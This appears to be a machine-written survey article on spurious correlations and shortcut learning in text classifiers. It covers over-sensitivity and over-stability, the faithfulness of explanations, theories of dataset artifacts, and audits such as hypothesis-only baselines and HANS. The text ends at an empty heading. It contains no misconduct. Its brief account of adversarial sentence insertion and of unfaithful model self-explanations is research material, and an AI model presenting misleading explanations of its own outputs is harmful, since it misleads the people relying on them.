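# How people and neural text classifiers respond to small changes in wording, and what spurious correlations mean for trust in explanations

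## What counts as a subtle change and as a spurious correlation

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns one label from a fixed list to a piece of text. Companies and researchers use classifiers to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, catch abusive comments, or file news articles by topic. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which learn the task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. They do well on average but have two well-known weaknesses. They sometimes change the label when someone rewords a text in a way that no human reader would think mattered, and they sometimes rely on words that are irrelevant to the task. Both weaknesses matter to anyone who checks a classifier by looking at an explanation of its output, because the explanation may not reveal that the label had a bad basis.

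### From words to a label

The easiest classifier to understand gives every word in its vocabulary a weight. To label a review, it adds up the weights of the words in it and chooses positive if the total is above zero and negative if it is below. A standard formula turns the total $s$ into a probability of the positive label, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a total of zero gives 50%. This kind of classifier is called a "bag of words" because it ignores word order.

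The weights come from training. A developer collects texts that people have already labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the classifier's loss on those texts as small as possible. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. If a review is labelled "positive" and the classifier gives that label a probability of only 50%, the algorithm slightly raises the weight of every word in the review, including both "wonderful" and the director's name. The labels don't show which words are reasons for them, so over thousands of reviews each word ends up with whatever weight helps to predict the labels.

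Neural networks replace the single weight per word with millions or billions of numbers across many layers, so a word's effect can depend on its neighbours. They are trained on the same principle. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

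A large language model can do the same job without being trained on that task. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes these models as neural networks that learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues, often with further training to follow instructions. The user writes a prompt that contains the review and asks for a label. A prompt is "zero-shot" if it includes no solved examples and "few-shot" if it includes a few. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting the label. Researchers can check which label word ("positive" or "negative") the model rates as more probable as the next word, or they can let the model write an answer and search it for a label. With the second method, an answer that contains no label or more than one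 counts as unlabelled.

When a model is prompted, the wording of the question can matter as well as the wording of the text. Pecher and colleagues tried ten phrasings of each kind of prompt. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, and the next-word method, prompts that gave no instructions reached a mean accuracy of 69.2% on film-review sentiment, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points across the ten phrasings. Prompts that stated the task and listed the labels reached 85.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. So some of what looks like instability in the model comes from vagueness in the question. Vagueness doesn't explain all of it, because on news topics the clearer prompts did worse by the same measure for all the models they tried. Those models are also small and by now old. These results concern sensitivity to how someone asks. Sensitivity to the text itself, where the question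 stays fixed and only the review changes, is a separate matter and the one to compare with human readers.

### An invented example

Here is an invented example. A bag-of-words classifier for film reviews gives "failure" a weight of −0.8, "Spielberg" +1.1 and "Seagal" −1.0, and gives zero to every other word below. (Steven Spielberg is a successful director; Steven Seagal is an actor best known for martial-arts films. The numbers are fictional, but Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, found all three words among the heavily weighted ones in a real review classifier.)

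"A Spielberg failure" scores 1.1 − 0.8 = +0.3, a 57% probability of positive, so the classifier labels it positive. "A Seagal failure" scores −1.0 − 0.8 = −1.8, a 14% probability of positive, so the classifier labels it negative. A reader calls both negative. The classifier correctly gives "failure" a negative weight in both phrases, but the positive weight on Spielberg's name outweighs it in the first.

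*Over-sensitivity* means changing the answer when the correct answer has not changed, as this classifier does when Seagal is swapped for Spielberg. *Over-stability* means keeping the answer when the meaning has changed or been destroyed, for example by shuffling the words. The classifier is over-stable too. "Not" has no weight, so "a failure", "not a failure" and any shuffled version of either get the same score.

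Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, wrote a set of edits to test for each fault. Their "Should-Not-Change" edits include paraphrases ("She bought a bike" becomes "She purchased a bicycle") and errors such as swapping two words. Their "Should-Change" edits add a negation or substitute an antonym, such as changing "install" to "uninstall" in advice about a program. An evaluation needs both sets because a model that gave the same output to every input would pass all the Should-Not-Change tests.

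### Same meaning, same label

An edit is *meaning-preserving* if the text says the same thing afterwards, and *label-preserving* if the correct label stays the same, even if the meaning changes. When the label depends only on what the text says, as in sentiment classification, every meaning-preserving edit is also label-preserving. But a label-preserving edit can change the meaning. In the name swap, for example, the sentences about a Seagal film and a Spielberg film make different claims, but both are complaints.

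The invented classifier handles three small edits as follows.

| Edit | Same meaning? | Same correct label? | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a Spielberg failure" → "a Spielberg flop" | yes, near enough | yes | +0.3 → +1.1 | positive both times |
| "a Seagal failure" → "a Spielberg failure" | no | yes | −1.8 → +0.3 | negative, then positive |
| "a failure" → "not a failure" | no | no | −0.8 → −0.8 | negative both times |

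The "flop" edit shows that a classifier can be consistent and still wrong. The classifier keeps its answer under a paraphrase, as it should, but the answer is wrong both times, and the classifier's confidence in it rises from 57% to 75% after the edit. A test that only counts changed answers would score this as a success.

The number of words an edit changes is also a poor guide to whether it is subtle in the relevant sense. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) point out that a little noise doesn't change what a photograph shows, whereas changing one word can alter what a paragraph says. They considered paraphrase as the natural equivalent for text, but reliable paraphrases are hard to generate, so they instead added a whole sentence to a passage, written so that it did not contradict the correct answer. One passage reported that the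 quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. A system correctly named Elway as the 38-year-old quarterback, but it named Jeff Dean after they appended a sentence about a Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

Like the name swap, that edit changes the meaning but preserves the correct answer. The distinction still applies, although the task is question answering rather than classification. The example also shows that the same error can fit both labels. Judged by its output, the system is over-sensitive as defined above, because it changed its answer when the correct answer had not changed. Jia and Liang call the error over-stability because they think it happens when the system fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. Both descriptions are fair, but figures for "over-stability" from different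 papers may measure different things.

Label-preserving edits allow an experimenter a much wider range of changes than strict paraphrases do, but somebody has to check, usually by asking human readers, that the correct label is still the same.

### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither quantity causes the other and they move together by chance or because something else causes both. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. They note that a model could still predict the tide reasonably well from the brightness.

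Machine-learning researchers rarely use that definition. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found that about 4% gave a causal account of spuriousness. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do social or ethical harm (28%), or was not something a human would use (18%). Many papers gave more than one reason.

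For "Spielberg", the grounds mostly lead to the same conclusion. The name is not part of the verdict, a reader would not count it as part of one, and the correlation breaks as soon as he makes a bad film. If he never does, the correlation holds and a test on new reviews shows no problem, but the name is still no reason to call a given sentence favourable. Relevance is therefore a sensible basis for a definition when comparing models with readers. A *spurious correlation* is a link in the data between a feature of the text and a label, where the feature is no reason for the label. A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses. Data can contain many spurious correlations that a particular model has not learned.

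This definition requires a person to decide what counts as a reason, so part of the gap between people and models comes from how the terms are defined. Bell and Wang raise a related worry that the human-likeness standard in particular assumes a settled account of how people do the task, which nobody has for most tasks.

Some words that researchers call spurious are necessary for understanding a sentence. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare the director's name with the word "not" in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In a standard NLI dataset, negation words correlate with the label "contradiction", partly because the people who wrote the examples often produced a contradiction by negating the original sentence. A model should not output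 "contradiction" every time "not" appears, but it can't do the task well if it ignores the word.

They separate the two cases with a pair of probabilities, both about the correct label rather than about any model's output:

- The *probability of necessity* applies to texts that have the feature and the label. It is the chance that the correct label would change if something else stood in the feature's place.
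- The *probability of sufficiency* applies to texts that have neither. It is the chance that putting the feature in would produce the label.

"Spielberg" has about zero necessity and about zero sufficiency. "Not" has high necessity for contradiction but low sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, so both words are spurious. They concede that, read strictly, this definition makes nearly every word spurious, since context can modify any word. Even "failure" is not fully sufficient, as the phrase "anything but a failure" shows.

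A model should ignore the name entirely, so an experimenter can swap names and expect the output to stay the same. But the model should use "not" together with the rest of the sentence, so if replacing "not" changes the output, that isn't evidence of a shortcut. The name swap is a *counterfactual edit*, a minimal change to one feature made to see whether the output depends on it. Such an edit tests cleanly for shortcuts only when the feature should make no difference.

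### Explanations, and the argument against trusting them

A user who asks why the classifier rejected "a Seagal failure" can be given a *feature attribution*, which scores each input word for its contribution to the prediction. Software often displays these scores as highlighting. For a bag-of-words model, the attribution is just the words' weights, −1.0 for "Seagal" and −0.8 for "failure". A neural network has no such list of weights, so attribution methods have to estimate each word's contribution.

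In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe two standards by which people usually judge an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the prediction, and *plausibility* is how convincing it is to humans. Highlighting only "failure" here would be highly plausible but not very faithful, because it would leave out "Seagal", which contributed more to the prediction. Highlighting "Seagal" more strongly than "failure" would be faithful but would look odd. Because the classifier labels this sentence correctly, checking its accuracy here would not reveal that it relies more on "Seagal" than on "failure".

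Even a direct check can miss the problem. If "Seagal" is deleted, the score is still negative, at −0.8, so the name appears to have made no difference. But replacing it with "Spielberg" flips the output. Whether the name "drove" the prediction therefore depends partly on what it is compared with, which is part of why faithfulness is hard to measure.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who consults a model's forecast of reoffending and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They add that human approval cannot establish faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) extends the concern to language models, which can write a *self-explanation* of why they gave an answer.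 A self-explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still obscure a spurious correlation.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws on social science to argue that people understand an explanation as a chain of causes plus an intention behind it. Someone who sees a translation system always render "doctor" as a man may credit the system with a belief that all doctors are men, though it has no explicit beliefs. Similarly, a user may trust a classifier more when its highlighted words are the ones the user would have picked. People also do not seem to be good at working out causes from a model's own text. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested this directly by asking 80 people which steps in a model's written reasoning depended on which. They got 29% right, where guessing would get 25%.

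Together, these points give a reason to distrust explanations, since an explanation may look reasonable even when the cause of the output is not. People treat sentences alike when the differences between them don't bear on the question. Models often treat such sentences differently, so at least some of the time their outputs depend on something that would not affect a reader's judgement. But people read explanations with human reasons in mind. Shown the word "failure" in bold, they assume that the classifier labelled the review negative because the reviewer thinks the film failed. If the classifier relied on "Seagal" instead, nothing in the display prompts them to look for it, and the more sensible the highlighted word, the less reason they have to keep looking.

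## Theory: why training rewards correlations that people reject

Training lowers the loss, and any word that appears more often with one label than the other can help lower it, whether or not the word is a reason for the label. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews, and a word occurs in 1,000 of them, 580 of which are positive. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A classifier that uses only this word has an average loss on these reviews of 0.693 if it gives "positive" a probability of 50%, and 0.680 if it gives 58%. The gain is tiny, but a real vocabulary contains thousands of such words.

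This explains why classifiers pick up correlations. It is harder to say which ones they should ignore, and researchers have given conflicting answers.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries information about the label on its own. With two labels, each label would apply to half of the texts containing any given word. They argue that language tasks should meet this standard because meaning comes from how words combine. Most reviews that contain "amazing" are favourable, but a competent reader knows that the word also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences and doesn't judge by the word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is an artifact of how the data was produced. They concede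 that the correlation with "amazing" can help a developer who only wants accurate labels for film reviews, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know whether the model understands how people express sentiment.

Their test for an artifact compares the share of a word's examples that have a given label, $\hat{p}$, with the share expected if the word were uninformative, $p_0$, where $n$ is the number of examples containing the word:

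$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

For the word above, $z = 0.08/\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or about 5.1. An uninformative word would score that high by chance about once in five million tries. The same 58% share gives a $z$ of 1.6 in 100 examples and 16 in 10,000, so $z$ measures the strength of the evidence for a correlation rather than the strength of the correlation itself.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, an NLI dataset with three labels (so $p_0$ is 1/3) and about 28,000 distinct words. Testing that many words produces false positives, so they tightened the significance threshold in proportion to the number of words, to a $z$ of roughly 5. Earlier work had looked for words that appear mostly with one label, such as "nobody". The test also finds common words that are only slightly associated with a label, including "for" and "to" (with neutral) and "there" and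 "near" (with entailment).

These slight correlations between words and labels affect trained models too. Gardner and colleagues took a small neural network trained on SNLI and gave it one word at a time as its entire input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ against the 50 with the lowest. On average, the network gave the label a higher probability for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a similar network trained on an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they admit, so these figures may not hold for words in whole sentences.

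They explain artifacts by modeling annotators' habits as a process of rejection. A person comes up with a text, and if it contains "amazing" and is negative, the person discards it with probability $r$ and tries again. Out of every 100 texts containing "amazing", the 50 positive ones are all kept, along with $50(1-r)$ of the negative ones, so the positive share is $1/(2-r)$. A rejection rate of 28% produces the 58% in the example. They don't claim that people really write this way, only that the resulting data look similar. Collecting more data from the same people doesn't help, because the share stays at 58% while $z$ keeps growing. Adding annotators helps only as far as their habits differ, and shared instructions and common usage make those habits more alike.

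Rewriting existing examples is another possible remedy. Gardner and colleagues show, under independence assumptions they call very strong, that the only practical way for edits to remove the bias is to flip the correct label about half the time. They compared two sets of edits from an earlier project that Gardner also led. For yes/no questions, the median flip rate per word was 43%, and almost no word stood out as predictive after editing. For film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the words remained about as predictive as before.

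Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words leaves some shortcuts in place, while balancing every combination of words removes the useful signal too. In their example, a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so single words are balanced. But a model can memorise the four pairs and then misclassify "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it would leave nothing to learn from these phrases, since the label depends entirely on the pair. In general, once a developer has balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, no signal remains. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing could remove the shortcuts and keep the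 signal.

### Predicting the label and changing it

The strict view treats "amazing" and "pizza" alike if both correlate with positive reviews. Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this conflates two ideals. A word is *uninformative* if the labels have the same distribution whether or not it appears. The label is *invariant* to a word if replacing the word never changes the correct label. He uses a toy grammar to show that neither property implies the other.

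In his grammar, sentences about pizza tend to be positive and sentences about sushi tend to be negative. Suppose 80% of the pizza sentences are positive. The word "pizza" then helps predict the sentiment, yet changing "the pizza was great" to "the sushi was great" does not change the sentiment.

A word can also determine a sentence's sentiment without being correlated with it. In Eisenstein's small grammar, a positive sentence can contain either "was great" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one either "was disappointing" or "wasn't great". If writers used all four forms equally often, "great" would occur in as many negative sentences as positive ones and would be uninformative, but replacing it with "disappointing" would still reverse the sentiment every time. In practice, writers mostly prefer the direct form. If they used it nine times out of ten, 90% of the sentences containing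 "great" would be positive, and it would be odd to call that a bias in the data. Eisenstein therefore thinks that Gardner and colleagues blame annotators' "bias and priming effects" for too many correlations. In a larger grammar, the conditions for every word to be uninformative would almost never hold.

He recommends worrying about words that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change the correct label, such as "pizza" but not "great" in a review. Word counts can show that "pizza" predicts the label, but you have to understand the task to know that the dish doesn't affect the sentiment. So the single-word test is useful mainly for finding possible spurious correlations.

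### Whether the text causes the label

Eisenstein's invariance concerns the correct label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a matching property for the model. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the output, such as a film's genre, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have read if $Z$ had been $z$. A classifier $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$. Such a classifier gives a review the same output whether it is written about a comedy or a romance.

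Nobody can observe both versions of a real review, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a pattern that every invariant classifier's predictions must show on ordinary data. The pattern depends on how the labels arose. A reviewer with a star rating in mind writes a text to explain it, so the rating causes the text. Helpfulness votes come from people who have read the review, so the text causes the votes.

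If 70% of comedies and 40% of horror films get good star ratings, even a perfect classifier that ignored genre would give favourable labels to a larger share of comedies than of horror films. Forcing the two rates to be equal would make it less accurate. Instead, among reviews with the same true rating, the classifier's outputs should have the same distribution in every genre.

With helpfulness votes, let $Z$ be the review's sentiment, and suppose that book reviews are both more upbeat and more likely to get votes. Among reviews with equal votes, the gloomy ones had less help from the product type, so on average they must be better written. A classifier that judged only the writing would rightly score them higher. Here the outputs should have the same distribution for upbeat and gloomy reviews overall, without first matching them on votes. (If the correlation came from the way someone selected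 the data, and not from a common cause such as product type, the matched comparison can be the right one here too.)

Veitch and colleagues turned each requirement into a penalty added to the training loss and tried both on BERT, an early language model. In one test, they planted a signal in clothing reviews by altering the words "the" and "a". When they reversed the signal, the penalty suited to that data cut the share of predicted labels that flipped to 1.4%. The share was 2.8% at best with the other penalty, which also lowered accuracy. In a second test, the model classified products as clothing or not, and they swapped positive and negative adjectives. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty.

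Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can show the pattern these penalties require without being invariant, and that their theory assumes the part of the text unaffected by $Z$ is also statistically independent of it. The direction of causation can also be disputed. Eisenstein notes that a writer may have a sentiment in mind before writing, while an annotator works out the label from the finished text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats sentiment as a cause of the text and concludes that changes in label frequency cause problems for invariant risk minimisation, a training method designed to find relationships that stay stable across datasets.

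### Irrelevant words and necessary words

Joshi and colleagues describe a word like "not" as necessary but not sufficient for predicting the label, so a classifier should not be invariant to it. A classifier should ignore an irrelevant feature such as a director's name, but it should use "not" together with the other words that the label depends on. Biased data can cause a classifier to ignore those other words, but so can a failure to learn a construction such as double negation, even from unbiased data.

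The same reasoning applies to "amazing". Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that readers need default meanings because most texts leave much of their context unstated. For example, a reader who assumes that someone is happy to receive a gift will usually be right. It is reasonable for a model to rely on such a default when the text gives no other evidence, but not to disregard evidence against it.

Necessary features are also harder to test, because a simple swap isn't enough. An experimenter has to compare texts that share the feature but have different correct labels, and those texts inevitably differ in other ways. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with word overlap in NLI. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and the two sentences share most of their words. But high overlap doesn't guarantee entailment. For pairs with high overlap and no entailment, the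 language model RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% on those from the dataset MNLI and 56.2% on those from HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs use grammar that is rare in MNLI, so some of those errors may come from unfamiliar constructions.

The same remedies also work differently for the two kinds of feature. Joshi and colleagues used a standard technique to remove a feature from a model's internal representation of the text. Removing a planted "!!", which had no bearing on the label, made little difference to accuracy, but removing word overlap caused a large drop on the hardest group of examples. Balancing the labels also worked less well for overlap. Models trained only on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels did poorly on low-overlap pairs, although overlap did not predict the label in training. One likely reason is that the two kinds of pair require different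 knowledge, with one requiring synonyms and the other requiring facts, such as that northern Canada is cold.

### Easy features and reliable features

A classifier can learn a shortcut because it predicts the label. This explains the bag-of-words classifier's weight on "Spielberg", since even a statistically ideal classifier would use the name if it added information. But neural networks sometimes rely on a feature more than its reliability justifies. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this over-reliance with two quantities. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

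They built artificial datasets in which each example combined two hidden features: a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was usually less reliable. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. Then they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the ideal classifier and called the excess *shortcut bias*. Networks preferred the more available feature when both were equally reliable, and they preferred the shortcut even when it was less reliable if it was available enough. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

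Hermann and colleagues also proved that a simplified two-layer network has no such bias if it is purely linear, but does if it includes ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative values with zero. In their formula, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. This figure depends on the proof's approximations, so it is better read as an illustration of the trade-off than as a prediction for a real network.

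Their experiments used number vectors and images, where a large background can outweigh a small object. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) found a similar pair of factors for text in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. How much a language model used a feature after further training depended on how easily they could extract the feature from the model beforehand and on the evidence in the new training data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency when the further training uses rewards instead of labelled examples. This would help explain why single words are such common shortcuts, since the presence of "not" is presumably easier to extract than the effect of "not" on the rest of a sentence.

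A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label are not fully separable in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that measured availability rose with the correlation. The measure could also miss a second shortcut that a network learned after the first.

### What theory leaves open

A given model may not use a correlation even if it is predictive and easy to extract, because models with different training histories can learn different rules from the same examples. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then gave them a task whose labels fitted both a surface rule and a grammatical one. The models preferred the grammatical rule only after enough of the earlier training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) found a similar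 difference between two versions of GPT-3, a long-outdated language model. Given ambiguous NLI examples in a prompt, the original version tended to rely on shallow features such as word overlap, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to rely on meaning.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. A model's outputs can also mislead an observer in the same way the data can. For example, a classifier may label reviews that mention Spielberg "positive" unusually often because those reviews also contain more praise. *UNMASK* (2026), an audit method for text classifiers, therefore tests such patterns with counterfactual edits before counting them as shortcuts.

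## Audits of datasets and trained classifiers

Training can reward any correlation with the label, but an audit is needed to find out which correlations a real dataset contains and which of them a trained classifier uses. The best-known early audits, from 2018 and 2019, mostly concerned natural language inference (NLI), where shortcuts are easy to look for because an auditor can hide one of the two sentences and see whether a classifier still guesses the label.

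### Guessing the label from half of the input

The crowd workers who wrote SNLI read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences about it (the hypotheses). One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely not true. The label says which of these a hypothesis is. It depends on both sentences, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which gets 34.3% of the test set right. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the single words and pairs of adjacent words in the hypotheses, and it got 67.0% right. On MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it got about 53% right, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

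They traced this to the workers' habits. Besides negating a caption, workers often contradicted it by saying that the people in it were sleeping, which rules out most activities. "Cat" signaled contradiction, probably because so many captions described dogs. To write an entailed sentence, workers tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a neutral one, they often added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words and punctuation marks in total were neutral. The instructions may have caused some of this. Their example paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

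*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI still treats "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI examples written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's examples did much better on other models' examples than on SNLI, so the models may share patterns of their own.

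None of this establishes what a classifier does when it is given both sentences. To investigate, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that explanation, but the hard examples may also be harder in other ways, and a model would have difficulty getting 72.7% of them right without using the premise.

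Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran a more direct test by taking examples that a partial-input model had labelled correctly and editing the rest of the input so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the artifacts would keep its old prediction. They found that models trained on the full input did use the edited context, even when the artifacts strongly favoured the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and to prompted language models, and found that some full-input models did rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and dataset. A hypothesis-only score is therefore best read as a measure of how accurate a classifier could be without using the premise.

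### A case where the cues explained nearly everything

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task in which the cues seem to explain almost all of the system's performance. The system reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements, called warrants, makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

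Untrained people averaged 79.8% on this task, and trained people averaged 90.9%. The best of 20 BERT runs reached 77%, which surprised Niven and Kao because the task doesn't provide the necessary knowledge about search engines and monopolies.

Niven and Kao then hid the claim and the reason, and BERT's best run still scored 71% from the warrants alone. The strongest single cue was "not". In 64% of the examples only one warrant contains it, and that warrant is correct in 61% of those examples. Always picking the warrant with "not", and guessing when the word didn't help, would score only about 57% on the whole dataset and under 52% on the test questions, where the correlation is weaker. BERT must therefore have combined "not" with other cues, and Niven and Kao found several, including "is", "do" and "will not".

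They attribute the whole 77% to such cues. Showing BERT the reason as well as the warrants added four points to its best score and showing it the claim added two, which together make up the missing six. That sum is not very convincing, since it adds up differences between best runs on a task where the runs varied a lot. (The median run with the full input scored 71.2%.)

Their other, much stronger test adds a negated copy of every test question. Negating the claim makes the wrong warrant the right one, so each word in the warrants occurs equally often in right and wrong answers. When BERT was trained on the original questions and given this test, its best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems right for this model and this dataset, which has only 1,210 training examples, but the result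 is little evidence of what a model could learn from more data. They give no human scores for the negated questions.

### HANS and the word-overlap rule

Hiding one of the two sentences can't expose a shortcut that depends on both. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. That rule works well on MNLI, where 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it.

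Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. Under one, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the other, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause it contains, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

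McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT. All four got nearly every true entailment right, but they mostly scored below 10% on the pairs that break the rule, where guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Some people found HANS difficult. The 95 crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%, while workers from the same platform had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), whereas the models predicted "entailment" almost every time. Total scores hide this difference, because a model that always predicts "entailment" gets 50% on HANS and so looks only somewhat worse than a crowd worker.

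McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's failure mainly to its training data. Other research had found that the same version of BERT could handle grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the knowledge but had not learned to apply it to inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, about 8% of its original size, BERT did very well on HANS. But some of what it learned was another shortcut. In one experiment, none of the added passive sentences entailed their hypotheses, and BERT then misclassified every passive sentence that did.

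RoBERTa, BERT's successor, does much better on pairs that break the broad word-overlap rule, even without any such help. *UNMASK* reports that it scored 80.5% on these pairs, against 9.5% for BERT. But RoBERTa scored only 30.2% on pairs that break the rule for unbroken runs of words and 40.7% on pairs that break the rule for clauses.

### Separating genuine words from spurious ones

Unlike McCoy and colleagues, who knew which rule they were looking for, Wang and Culotta wanted a method that would identify the spurious words among those a classifier weighted most heavily. They first had two people sort a few hundred of these words by hand, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Spurious words made up 90 of the 264 words from film reviews and 119 of the 219 from Kindle book reviews.

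The method looks for naturally occurring versions of the name swap. For each sentence containing the word, it searches the dataset for the most similar context without the word, then compares the two labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review, and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. The closest match for "under the direction of spielberg" is "under the direction of kevin", and both reviews are positive.

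Many words have no close match, so Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to tell spurious words from genuine ones using several measures, including how good each word's matches were. Given one spurious and one genuine word from film reviews, this classifier rated the spurious one as more likely to be spurious about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across four datasets of reviews and toxic comments, the figure ranged from 66% to 82%. The classifier was also fairly accurate on film-review words after training only on words from Kindle reviews.

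They then removed the suspicious words from the original classifiers. This raised scores on sentences where a spurious word suggests the wrong label, such as complaints about a Spielberg film, by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. Scores fell by about 20 points on sentences where the word suggests the right label. There were more of those sentences, so overall performance went down. A developer who looks only at the overall score would have a reason to keep the spurious words.

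Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* that this approach needs people to label some of the words. They look instead at how a language model's internal representation of a word changes during training. When they planted a correlation between "movie" and negative reviews, the words nearest to "movie" changed from ones like "film" and "music" to ones like "flawed" and "disappointing". But their score for spuriousness depends on a reference model trained without the planted correlation, and an auditor of a real dataset may not have one.

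### UNMASK: finding patterns and testing for their use

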